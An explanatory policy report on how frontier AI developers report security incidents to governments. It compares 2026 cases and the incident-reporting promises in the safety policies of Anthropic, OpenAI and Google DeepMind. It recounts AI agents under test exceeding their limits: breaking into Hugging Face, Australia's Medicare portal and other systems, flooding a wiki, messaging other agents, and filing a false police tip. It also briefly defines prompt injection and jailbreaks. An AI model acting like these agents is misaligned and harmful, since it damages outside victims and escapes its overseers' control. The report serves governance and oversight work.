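# Reporting frontier AI security incidents to governments: what policies and laws require, and what an alerting rule must specify

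## What a security incident is and why governments ask to be told

A security incident at an AI developer is a breach of the developer's systems or models, or a breach of someone else's systems by the developer's own model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers by law to report some of these incidents to a government body. US federal officials took up the subject later. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and soon afterwards put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to report them. Fischer and Presta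 (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that in practice companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Because capability is hard to measure for legal purposes, several laws instead use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

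A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and where the developer cannot monitor it.

Most leading developers also publish a frontier safety policy, a document on how the company manages severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists these three and urges developers to also adopt protocols for reporting worrying behaviour by their models.

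### Four kinds of incident

The most familiar kind of security incident is an intrusion into a developer's systems or the theft of its model weights. A hacker might get into the cloud account where a company trains its models and copy the weights. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers should tell governments, including complete incident reports on these outside breaches and on leaks by insiders.

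Insider misuse needs no break-in, because the person already has access. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over roughly a year. The files concerned the hardware and software of data centres that train large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft in January 2026. The judge threw out an additional conviction for economic espionage in August and later sentenced him to just under a year. Insiders can also use cruder methods. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

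In a control incident, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to act on its own) crosses limits set by its operator without being told to. The visa applications are an example. Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form online and submitted it. The US standards institute NIST, National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency CISA officially defined such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

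Finally, outsiders can defeat a model's safeguards. In a jailbreak, an attacker with a customer's access gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026), two NIST officials, give a related example of misuse in which a state opens several accounts with an AI provider and uses them to run offensive cyber operations.

The AI is the target in a theft incident and the source of the breach in a control incident, where the victim may be a company that has never dealt with the developer. Raunak and Cihon make much the same distinction between incidents with AI "as the object" and incidents with AI "as the subject". The distinction matters in practice because security teams have long experience of defending systems against intruders and very little of dealing with a system that is itself the intruder. NIST is considering revising its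 main incident-response guide in two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one covering attacks on AI systems and the other covering misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Existing response frameworks have gaps even for attacks, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists model theft, along with misalignment incidents, among the types that fall largely outside them.

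One event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Reuters reported in *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). This was an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose systems were the target, and a control incident for OpenAI. The two kinds of incident would also overlap if an agent copied its own model's weights to an outside server, because the AI would be both source and target. The three US agencies seem to have had this case in mind, since their practices single out channels for copying weights as a particular concern.

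Another borderline case is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. To a victim, this looks like an agent that has gone wrong by itself. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, explains that the agencies nonetheless treat the resulting actions as instructed. The event therefore belongs with attacks by outsiders and is not primarily a control incident.

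Such overlaps do little harm in a research database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that several ways of classifying incidents can usefully coexist, but that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine what people are obliged to do. A drafter who writes separate rules for different kinds of incident therefore has to say what happens when an event fits two of them, or when it takes weeks of investigation to tell which one it fits. For example, nobody may know on the first day whether an agent was hijacked or acted on its own.

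### Sharing, reporting and response

People often mean different activities when they talk about "reporting" AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Information sharing is voluntary and continuous. Developers, researchers and governments exchange what they know about threats and weaknesses with one another, without needing a particular event to prompt them. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It usually goes one way, from company to government, within a set period,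 and is usually required by law. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead the response, and government agencies join them in serious cases.

Suppose a developer finds that someone has stolen login details for the servers that hold its model weights. Cutting off the stolen access is response, notifying the authority named in law is reporting, and telling rival developers about the intruder's methods so they can check their own logs is sharing. All three may happen on the same afternoon, done by different people.

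An alerting requirement is a legal duty to notify a named government body of specified incidents by a deadline. The Forum gives two reasons to keep this duty separate from voluntary information sharing and from the government's capacity to respond. Companies will say less in a voluntary exchange if what they say there can trigger a legal duty to report, and receiving reports does not give a government staff who can act on them.

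Reporting an incident to a government is also different from telling anyone else. The US agencies' practices have separate steps for affected parties, government and the public. *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (The Vanguard USA) describes the last two: organisations should meet any reporting duties the law already imposes, voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Each audience needs different information. A victim has to know which of its systems the intruder touched. Other developers need the method of attack, which Kolt and colleagues would share with them while giving the model's architecture and training details only to government. The public may have to wait until someone has fixed the vulnerability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes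 that in other fields, agencies that collect reports sometimes pass summaries to other agencies, industry or the public, but reporting to a government does not replace telling the victim directly.

### The case for alerts and the case against

One reason to require alerts is that a developer has the model, the logs and the staff who can read them, while outsiders may have no evidence of an incident. Reuters reported that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests in 2026, and that two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Speed matters most when model weights are stolen, because the company cannot recall the copy and the thief can run, alter or pass it on indefinitely. An early alert lets a government look for the thief and warn whoever the copy might be used against. It may also protect other developers, since the same method could well work on them. *AI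 threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes notice within 24 hours so that an agency could first coordinate containment and later require other developers to strengthen their defences. Developers do not always know first, though, and a duty to report has no effect until they detect the incident. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged from the evidence available in July that OpenAI probably learned of the Hugging Face intrusion about a week late, from Hugging Face's public account (CNAS, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and that the company found them only in late July, when it audited its cybersecurity tests.

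The objections to reporting are mostly practical, and Kolt and colleagues had set down many of them by 2024. Gathering and writing up the facts takes staff time, often from the same people who are trying to contain the damage. Reports can leak, and one that describes how an intruder reached the weights would help the next intruder. A developer that reports also gives regulators and litigants evidence against itself, and a duty to disclose test results could lead some companies to test less. Officials in the US task force evidently share the worry about liability. In November 2026 they urged agencies to limit it for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions will bury serious reports under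 trivial ones. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow rules, but Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside companies, where staff must sort through a growing mass of automated alerts. Kolt and colleagues still favour reporting. To address the objections, they propose restricting who sees sensitive detail, funding the agencies that receive the reports, and creating safe harbours, which limit the legal use of a report against a developer that made it in good faith.

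### What an alerting requirement must settle

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges incident reporting arrangements by five criteria: an official channel, a legal obligation, explicit coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for passing the information on, and published records of specific incidents that officials have received or handled. These criteria are good for checking whether a country has a working system, but drafting a reporting duty, or judging a draft, requires answers to more precise questions.

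1. Who must report? The developer is the obvious candidate, but others may see the event first. When a Meta model exploited a weakness in a third party's service in 2026, an outside testing firm, Irregular, was running the evaluation.
2. What triggers the duty? The rule has to say which kinds of incident count, whether somebody must already have come to harm, and whether it reaches models that a company is still testing or uses only internally. Near misses, events that caused no incident or harm but foreseeably could have, divide opinion sharply. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them to voluntary sharing, while GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research organisation, would make reporting them mandatory.
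3. When is the report due? A deadline needs a length and a starting point. Seventy-two hours from the breach, from its discovery and from the end of an investigation can be months apart.
4. To whom does it go? Kolt and colleagues want a recipient that can keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and stay impartial. One agency may not have all of these qualities.
5. With what content? Early reports are thin, and a form that demands a root cause on the first day will get guesses.
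6. Under what protection? This covers who else may read the report, and whether a regulator or a court may use it against the company that sent it.
7. Enforced how? Besides a penalty, the government needs some way to find out about the incident that a developer kept to itself.

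## Incidents of 2026 and how long governments waited to hear of them

Most public evidence on how governments learn of AI incidents comes from cases that became public between July and October 2026. In nearly all of them, AI agents that a developer was training or testing reached external websites or computer systems and acted there in ways nobody had asked for. A smaller number were intrusions into developers' own systems. To test a reporting rule on these cases, a drafter needs to know when each event happened, when the developer detected it, and when the victim, a government and the public heard of it. For most of the cases, at least one of those dates is missing or disputed.

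### OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that the company had itself detected earlier that week and traced to an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had already reported the incident to law enforcement, so the first government body to hear of it heard from the victim, which did not yet know whose model was running the agents.

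Press accounts conflict on when OpenAI learned of the intrusion. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, wrote that the company was unaware of it until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI notified Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August supports the ten-day figure and dates the first warning signs much earlier than either account.

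In late May an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, which the on-call staff advised did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and told the software's supplier, JFrog, about the weakness the next day. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

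OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A new internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the breach, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the apparent link the same day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

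OpenAI therefore recognised the intrusion nine days after it began, and 55 days after the May activity that its team had noticed around the time. The Center for a New American Security's July judgement is partly right. OpenAI did learn of a breach at Hugging Face from the public post, but it took four more days to work out that its own agents were responsible. One small discrepancy remains. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which follows a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates the company's contact with Hugging Face to 16 July rather than 17 July.

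This chronology is OpenAI's own, and the outside review does not confirm it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour jointly with another research group, Redwood Research. Redwood explained that the work focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and that OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope, so the review is evidence of what the agents did that week but not of what OpenAI's staff understood in May or June. Still, OpenAI has little obvious motive to invent warnings that it failed to act on, and it conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the same conclusion in harsher terms.

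OpenAI's list of key events includes no notice to a government. The president's top technology adviser was monitoring the matter by 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced it, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, still asking for a briefing. A California official told a hearing in August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, listed questions for Congress, starting with whether OpenAI had identified the breach before or after Hugging Face did. OpenAI answered that question in its August report, five weeks after the announcement.

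### A German wiki and a software registry

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by agents calling themselves OpenAI systems between 11 May and 2 July 2026, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The site's volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and thought they were spam. Business Today (2026) reported that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand.

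The researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They took their findings to the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, who published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki, and the evidence suggests two different dates. The technology site tbreak, citing the researchers' findings, reported visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 June. Willison's timeline, based on the same work, shows edits falling to zero on 22 June. The researchers infer that employees found the agents and shut them down. Two people familiar with the matter gave Seetharaman and Satter a later date, saying that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks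 ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both could be true if the engineers who stopped the agents in June did not tell senior staff until August. If the June date is right, somebody at OpenAI knew that its agents were writing to an outside website almost three weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the public waited another 75 days to hear of it.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the wiki episode, but its spokesman declined to say when, so it is not publicly known whether the filing came before or after the Reuters story. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Nolan also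 reports OpenAI's defence that the wiki episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such things. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own reporting framework and disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months.

In May 2026 RubyGems, the registry from which Ruby programmers download shared code, stopped accepting new accounts during what a security manager who worked on its defence called a "major malicious attack". The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was behind it. RubyGems had detected the attack at once and told the public, so by the usual measures there was hardly any delay. Attribution took until 11 September, when three researchers from the group that had exposed the wiki episode published evidence that the attackers were OpenAI agents, as Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* records. For about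 four months, anyone investigating the attack had reason to look for a human criminal.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The Medicare case has the most complete dates, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from those papers. An OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. That was 83 days after the breach, or 84 counting from the US date, 18 June.

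The email went to an address for public tips about security weaknesses and called the matter a "security vulnerability", though it also explained that an OpenAI model had found and used the weakness, and it offered a briefing. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They had confirmed the weakness by 15 September and told the national cyber security centre that same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it on 24 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

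Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected to the use of a general mailbox. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Four weeks is a long time to validate the contents of a short email, but the team was working through a very large backlog of old runs, and this breach may not have looked urgent. The agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese's deputy called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

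The government caused part of the 97-day delay between the breach and the public announcement. Fourteen of those days came after OpenAI's email, and for most of that time the officials responsible for national cyber security and AI safety did not know about the breach. Sending the email to a better address might have shortened the delay by more than a week.

### Google and Anthropic

The 2026 incidents involved Google as well as OpenAI. Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during tests. The Indian Express called this the first known breakout by Google's AI.

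Anthropic's 20 visa applications became public in October. In a second incident, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September. The outside party in both cases was a government body, as it was in Australia, but telling the Philadelphia police about the incident would not inform anyone whose job is to watch for failures in AI systems.

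### Intrusions into developers' own systems

Governments have also not been told of attacks on the developers themselves. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff in April but did not tell the public or the FBI, The New York Times reported in July 2024. Executives had decided that the breach did not threaten national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but an intelligence agency would ordinarily make that judgement, using evidence that a company lacks.

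OpenAI was more open about a smaller intrusion in May 2026. Attackers had tampered with TanStack, a package of shared code, and the malicious version reached two employees' devices. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* relays OpenAI's account that the attackers gained limited access to internal source code repositories and took a small amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property.

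A report in October 2026 described red-teamers (security specialists who simulate attacks) gaining access to Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service. If Anthropic had authorised the exercise, there was no hostile intruder and the event was at most a near miss. It does suggest that attackers could still get into an AI company through the kind of system breached at OpenAI in 2023.

### The dates compared

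A dash in the table means that the accounts named above give no date.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Government told | Victim told | Public told | Came to light through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July (first warning signs in late May) | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | The victim |
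| OpenAI agents, DseWiki | 11 May–2 July 2026 | Disputed: 21 June or some weeks before 4 September | European Commission, by 7 September | — | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| RubyGems, attributed to OpenAI agents | May 2026 | — | — | — | May (attack); 11 September (attribution) | The victim, then outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI's own review |
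| Google's Gemini, three companies | — | — | — | — | September 2026 | — |
| Anthropic, visa applications | — | — | — | — | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | About 28 September | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | FBI not told | OpenAI was the victim | July 2024 | A newspaper |
| OpenAI, TanStack attack | May 2026 | May 2026 | — | OpenAI was the victim | May 2026 | — |

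The stage that caused the longest delay varied by incident. In the Medicare breach, detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to send its email. Detection also accounts for all 72 known days of delay in the Philadelphia tip case. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took nine days to recognise the agents as its own and one more to disclose the incident publicly. The RubyGems attack was visible from the start, but identifying the culprit took four months. The 2023 forum breach went undisclosed for at least 15 months after it was discovered, which was nearly all of the delay. Nondisclosure also accounts for nearly all of the DseWiki delay if OpenAI's staff found the agents in June.

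A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could have brought the Medicare notice forward by up to four weeks and led to the forum breach being reported to the FBI in spring 2023. It could not have shortened the 72 days that a false tip sat with the Philadelphia police. Reducing the delay before discovery requires better monitoring or a duty to review old logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a review, and Anthropic's July audit found its April break-ins.

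Outsiders brought at least four of the nine cases to light: Hugging Face, DseWiki, RubyGems and the forum breach. That share reflects where people could look more than how often developers conceal incidents. Hugging Face monitored its own servers, the wiki kept a public history of its edits, and the RubyGems attackers left their packages in a public registry. The Medicare portal incident left no comparable evidence for outsiders to find, and Services Australia acted only after OpenAI's email. OpenAI also drew unusual scrutiny after July, which partly explains why it appears so often in the table.

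## What the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frontier safety policies before their models broke into other people's systems in 2026. The policies cover at length the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each company plans, but contain much less on whom the company will tell when its security fails. Anyone checking whether a policy obliges a company to alert a government has to distinguish sentences that create that obligation from several similar kinds that don't.

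### How to read a policy for a duty to notify

The quickest way to start looking for a commitment to report incidents to governments is to search a policy for "notify", "report", "government", "authorities" and "incident", though most matches will concern something else. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, "report" usually refers to a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. Anthropic also commits to "promptly notify" its own board of a serious breach of the policy.

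Where a sentence concerns telling a government, the details to record are what triggers the notice, how soon it is due, who receives it, what it must contain and how firmly the company has committed itself. "Will" normally binds the company, while "may", "aim to" and "where appropriate" leave the decision with it. But "will" does not always mark a firm commitment. Anthropic's policy includes a table of planned safeguards with many sentences beginning "we will". According to a footnote, the table only summarises plans from elsewhere, and some of them come from a separate roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments". A condition such as "if we assess" also weakens a promise, because outsiders cannot show that the company broke it unless they know what the company concluded.

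A promise to notify a government when a model becomes dangerously capable is different from a promise to notify it when security fails. Suppose tests in March show that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Notifying the government then gives it time to prepare. In June an intruder copies the model's weights. The model's capabilities haven't changed since March, so a promise based on capability doesn't require the company to report the theft, even though somebody should now start looking for the thief.

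A promise to report incidents as the law requires can also mislead, because it does not extend to events that no law covers. Such promises tend to appear in compliance frameworks, which companies publish because a law or code obliges them to describe their safety practices. A developer may have both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy with similar names, so a reader needs to check both. The Frontier Model Forum points out that companies can also report to authorities voluntarily. A company can drop a voluntary promise by revising its policy, however, so a reader also needs to know which version is in force. Anthropic, for example, put five editions of its policy into force between February and July 2026.

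One case is enough to test all of these documents. An intruder copies a frontier model's weights, and the company confirms the theft two days later. Nobody has yet used the copy to harm anyone. Would the company's own policy require it to tell a government?

### What the companies promised in 2025

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the companies' commitments. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It also found that Anthropic had made a firm promise to notify a government when a model crossed a danger threshold, Google DeepMind had made a weaker one, and OpenAI had made none.

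Anthropic's promise relied on its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, for models without capabilities Anthropic considered potentially catastrophic. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft and misuse, including automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic now applies ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

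In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required protections stronger than ASL-2. This is a firm commitment with a fairly clear trigger, because Anthropic had to decide which standard each model needed anyway. However, it sets no deadline, names no agency and doesn't specify what the notice must contain. It also depends only on a model's capability, so it would not have covered the theft of a model held under ASL-2, because theft doesn't change which protections a model needs. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, did include a commitment to develop safety procedures for "incident scenarios", but these were internal.

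Version 2.2 also removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Anthropic (2026) reasoned in the policy's changelog that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by defeating a model's safeguards than by stealing its weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. This may be a sensible way to decide where security money goes, but it means that Anthropic accepted some risk of theft by an insider without promising to tell a government if one happened.

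Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under version 3.0, from 2025, if the company assesses that a model has reached such a level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so would help make frontier AI safe. The Institute noted that the company had carried this commitment over from version 2.0. Google DeepMind decides whether the model has reached the level, whether the risk is material, which authorities are appropriate and whether sharing would help, and even then it only aims to share. The company has revised the framework at least twice, so this wording is worth checking against the latest edition.

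OpenAI told the Institute in its survey response that it had formal incident response plans, designated response leads, staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, which it had used when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. These measures are useful for containing damage, but they don't involve telling a government.

All three companies had also joined the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. It covers "unauthorized access" to frontier models, which is closer to weight theft than anything in the safety policies. However, the member firms share information with one another, and the Institute found that the details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

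### Anthropic after the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a full rewrite, on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could end up setting the pace. It kept the ASL labels for safeguards already in use but stopped listing controls for future levels, having come to see such lists as "overly rigid".

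The promise to notify a US government entity does not appear in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's changelog does not mention the removal. Its entries for the four smaller revisions after February describe other changes, so Anthropic most likely removed the promise in the February rewrite. It may have done so for an innocent reason. Anthropic had already introduced ASL-3 protections and no longer measured future models against numbered levels, so "stronger than ASL-2" was no longer very useful as a trigger. But the new policy still has capability thresholds, including one for models that could help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic could have attached the promise to those.

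At that threshold the company instead plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers. A government would not learn of an incident from this policy advice. The other relevant passage concerns staff who report that Anthropic has broken its own policy. If the company confirms such a report and finds a material safety risk, it will tell the board and "may provide public notice". The passage does not mention government.

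Risk Reports are the most likely place for Anthropic to disclose an intrusion, but the disclosure could come months later. Each report covers Anthropic's models and actions up to a cut-off date that can fall 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months later. A theft just after one cut-off could therefore go unreported for about seven months. Even then, the policy would require Anthropic to discuss the theft only if it involved a noteworthy change or lapse in the safeguards, and the company may redact details to protect public safety. Anthropic does publish some risk analyses between reports, but in response to a more capable or more dangerous model, not a breach.

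Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. These logs could reveal a theft much sooner, but the company would still have to decide whom to tell.

Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 ahead of California's new AI safety law. Anthropic said the framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law. In the same announcement, it praised the California law for including incident reporting and for preventing developers from quietly dropping transparency practices later. Anthropic did not list its promise to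 notify the US government among those practices, and the promise was gone from the voluntary policy by July 2026 at the latest.

Version 3.4 came into force three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began, so it does not respond to that summer's incidents. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed a law that defines a "critical safety incident". The law would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in several existing laws, if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research and development budget for AI exceeds $1 billion. The proposal does not commit Anthropic to anything until a government acts on it.

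### OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI also has two documents. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, describes the company's own approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, was written to satisfy the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

According to the governance framework's section on incidents, OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. It expects to learn of problems from sources including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then judge how serious an event is, investigate the cause and contain the damage.

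On external reporting, OpenAI commits to analysing whether the law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under voluntary commitments. If an incident is reportable, OpenAI says it will gather information from its investigation and repair work and report to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". This commitment to report is firm, but it has no effect where no law applies, because the applicable law determines the trigger, deadline and recipient.

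OpenAI's framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code, so a regulator can identify which company must report. The framework is less clear about unreleased models. OpenAI's risk assessment covers models in internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Several of the 2026 incidents involved models that OpenAI was still training or testing.

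The order of the steps could also cause delay. OpenAI plans to base its report on the results of an investigation, which makes the report better informed but later. A legal deadline of a day or two would force it to report first and investigate afterwards. Without such a deadline, the natural order is to investigate first, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, when it spent 29 days checking the facts before sending a short email.

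OpenAI does not appear to have made a general voluntary promise to notify governments of security incidents. Such a promise would most likely appear in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no such promise anywhere in OpenAI's published commitments. In September 2026, the company said it was still working on proposed mechanisms for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It would probably not need to propose them if it already had a general commitment.

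### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI's main change after the summer was a voluntary framework for publishing cases of misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The German wiki incident prompted the framework. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident partly because it "didn’t amount to a security incident". The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the episode did not fit neatly into the European code's categories of security breach and serious harm. An agent that fills someone's website with messages has done something wrong, but it may not have stolen or damaged anything.

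OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and investigators then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

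The most serious incidents therefore have the loosest deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. OpenAI actually told the public one day after it recognised its own agents in that breach, faster than the new framework would have required. OpenAI has a reason for this design, because complex cases take longer to understand and a hasty account may be wrong or expose a victim's weakness. Drafters of alerting rules usually deal with this by asking for a short initial notice and a fuller report later, but OpenAI's published tracks include no such two-stage process for complex cases.

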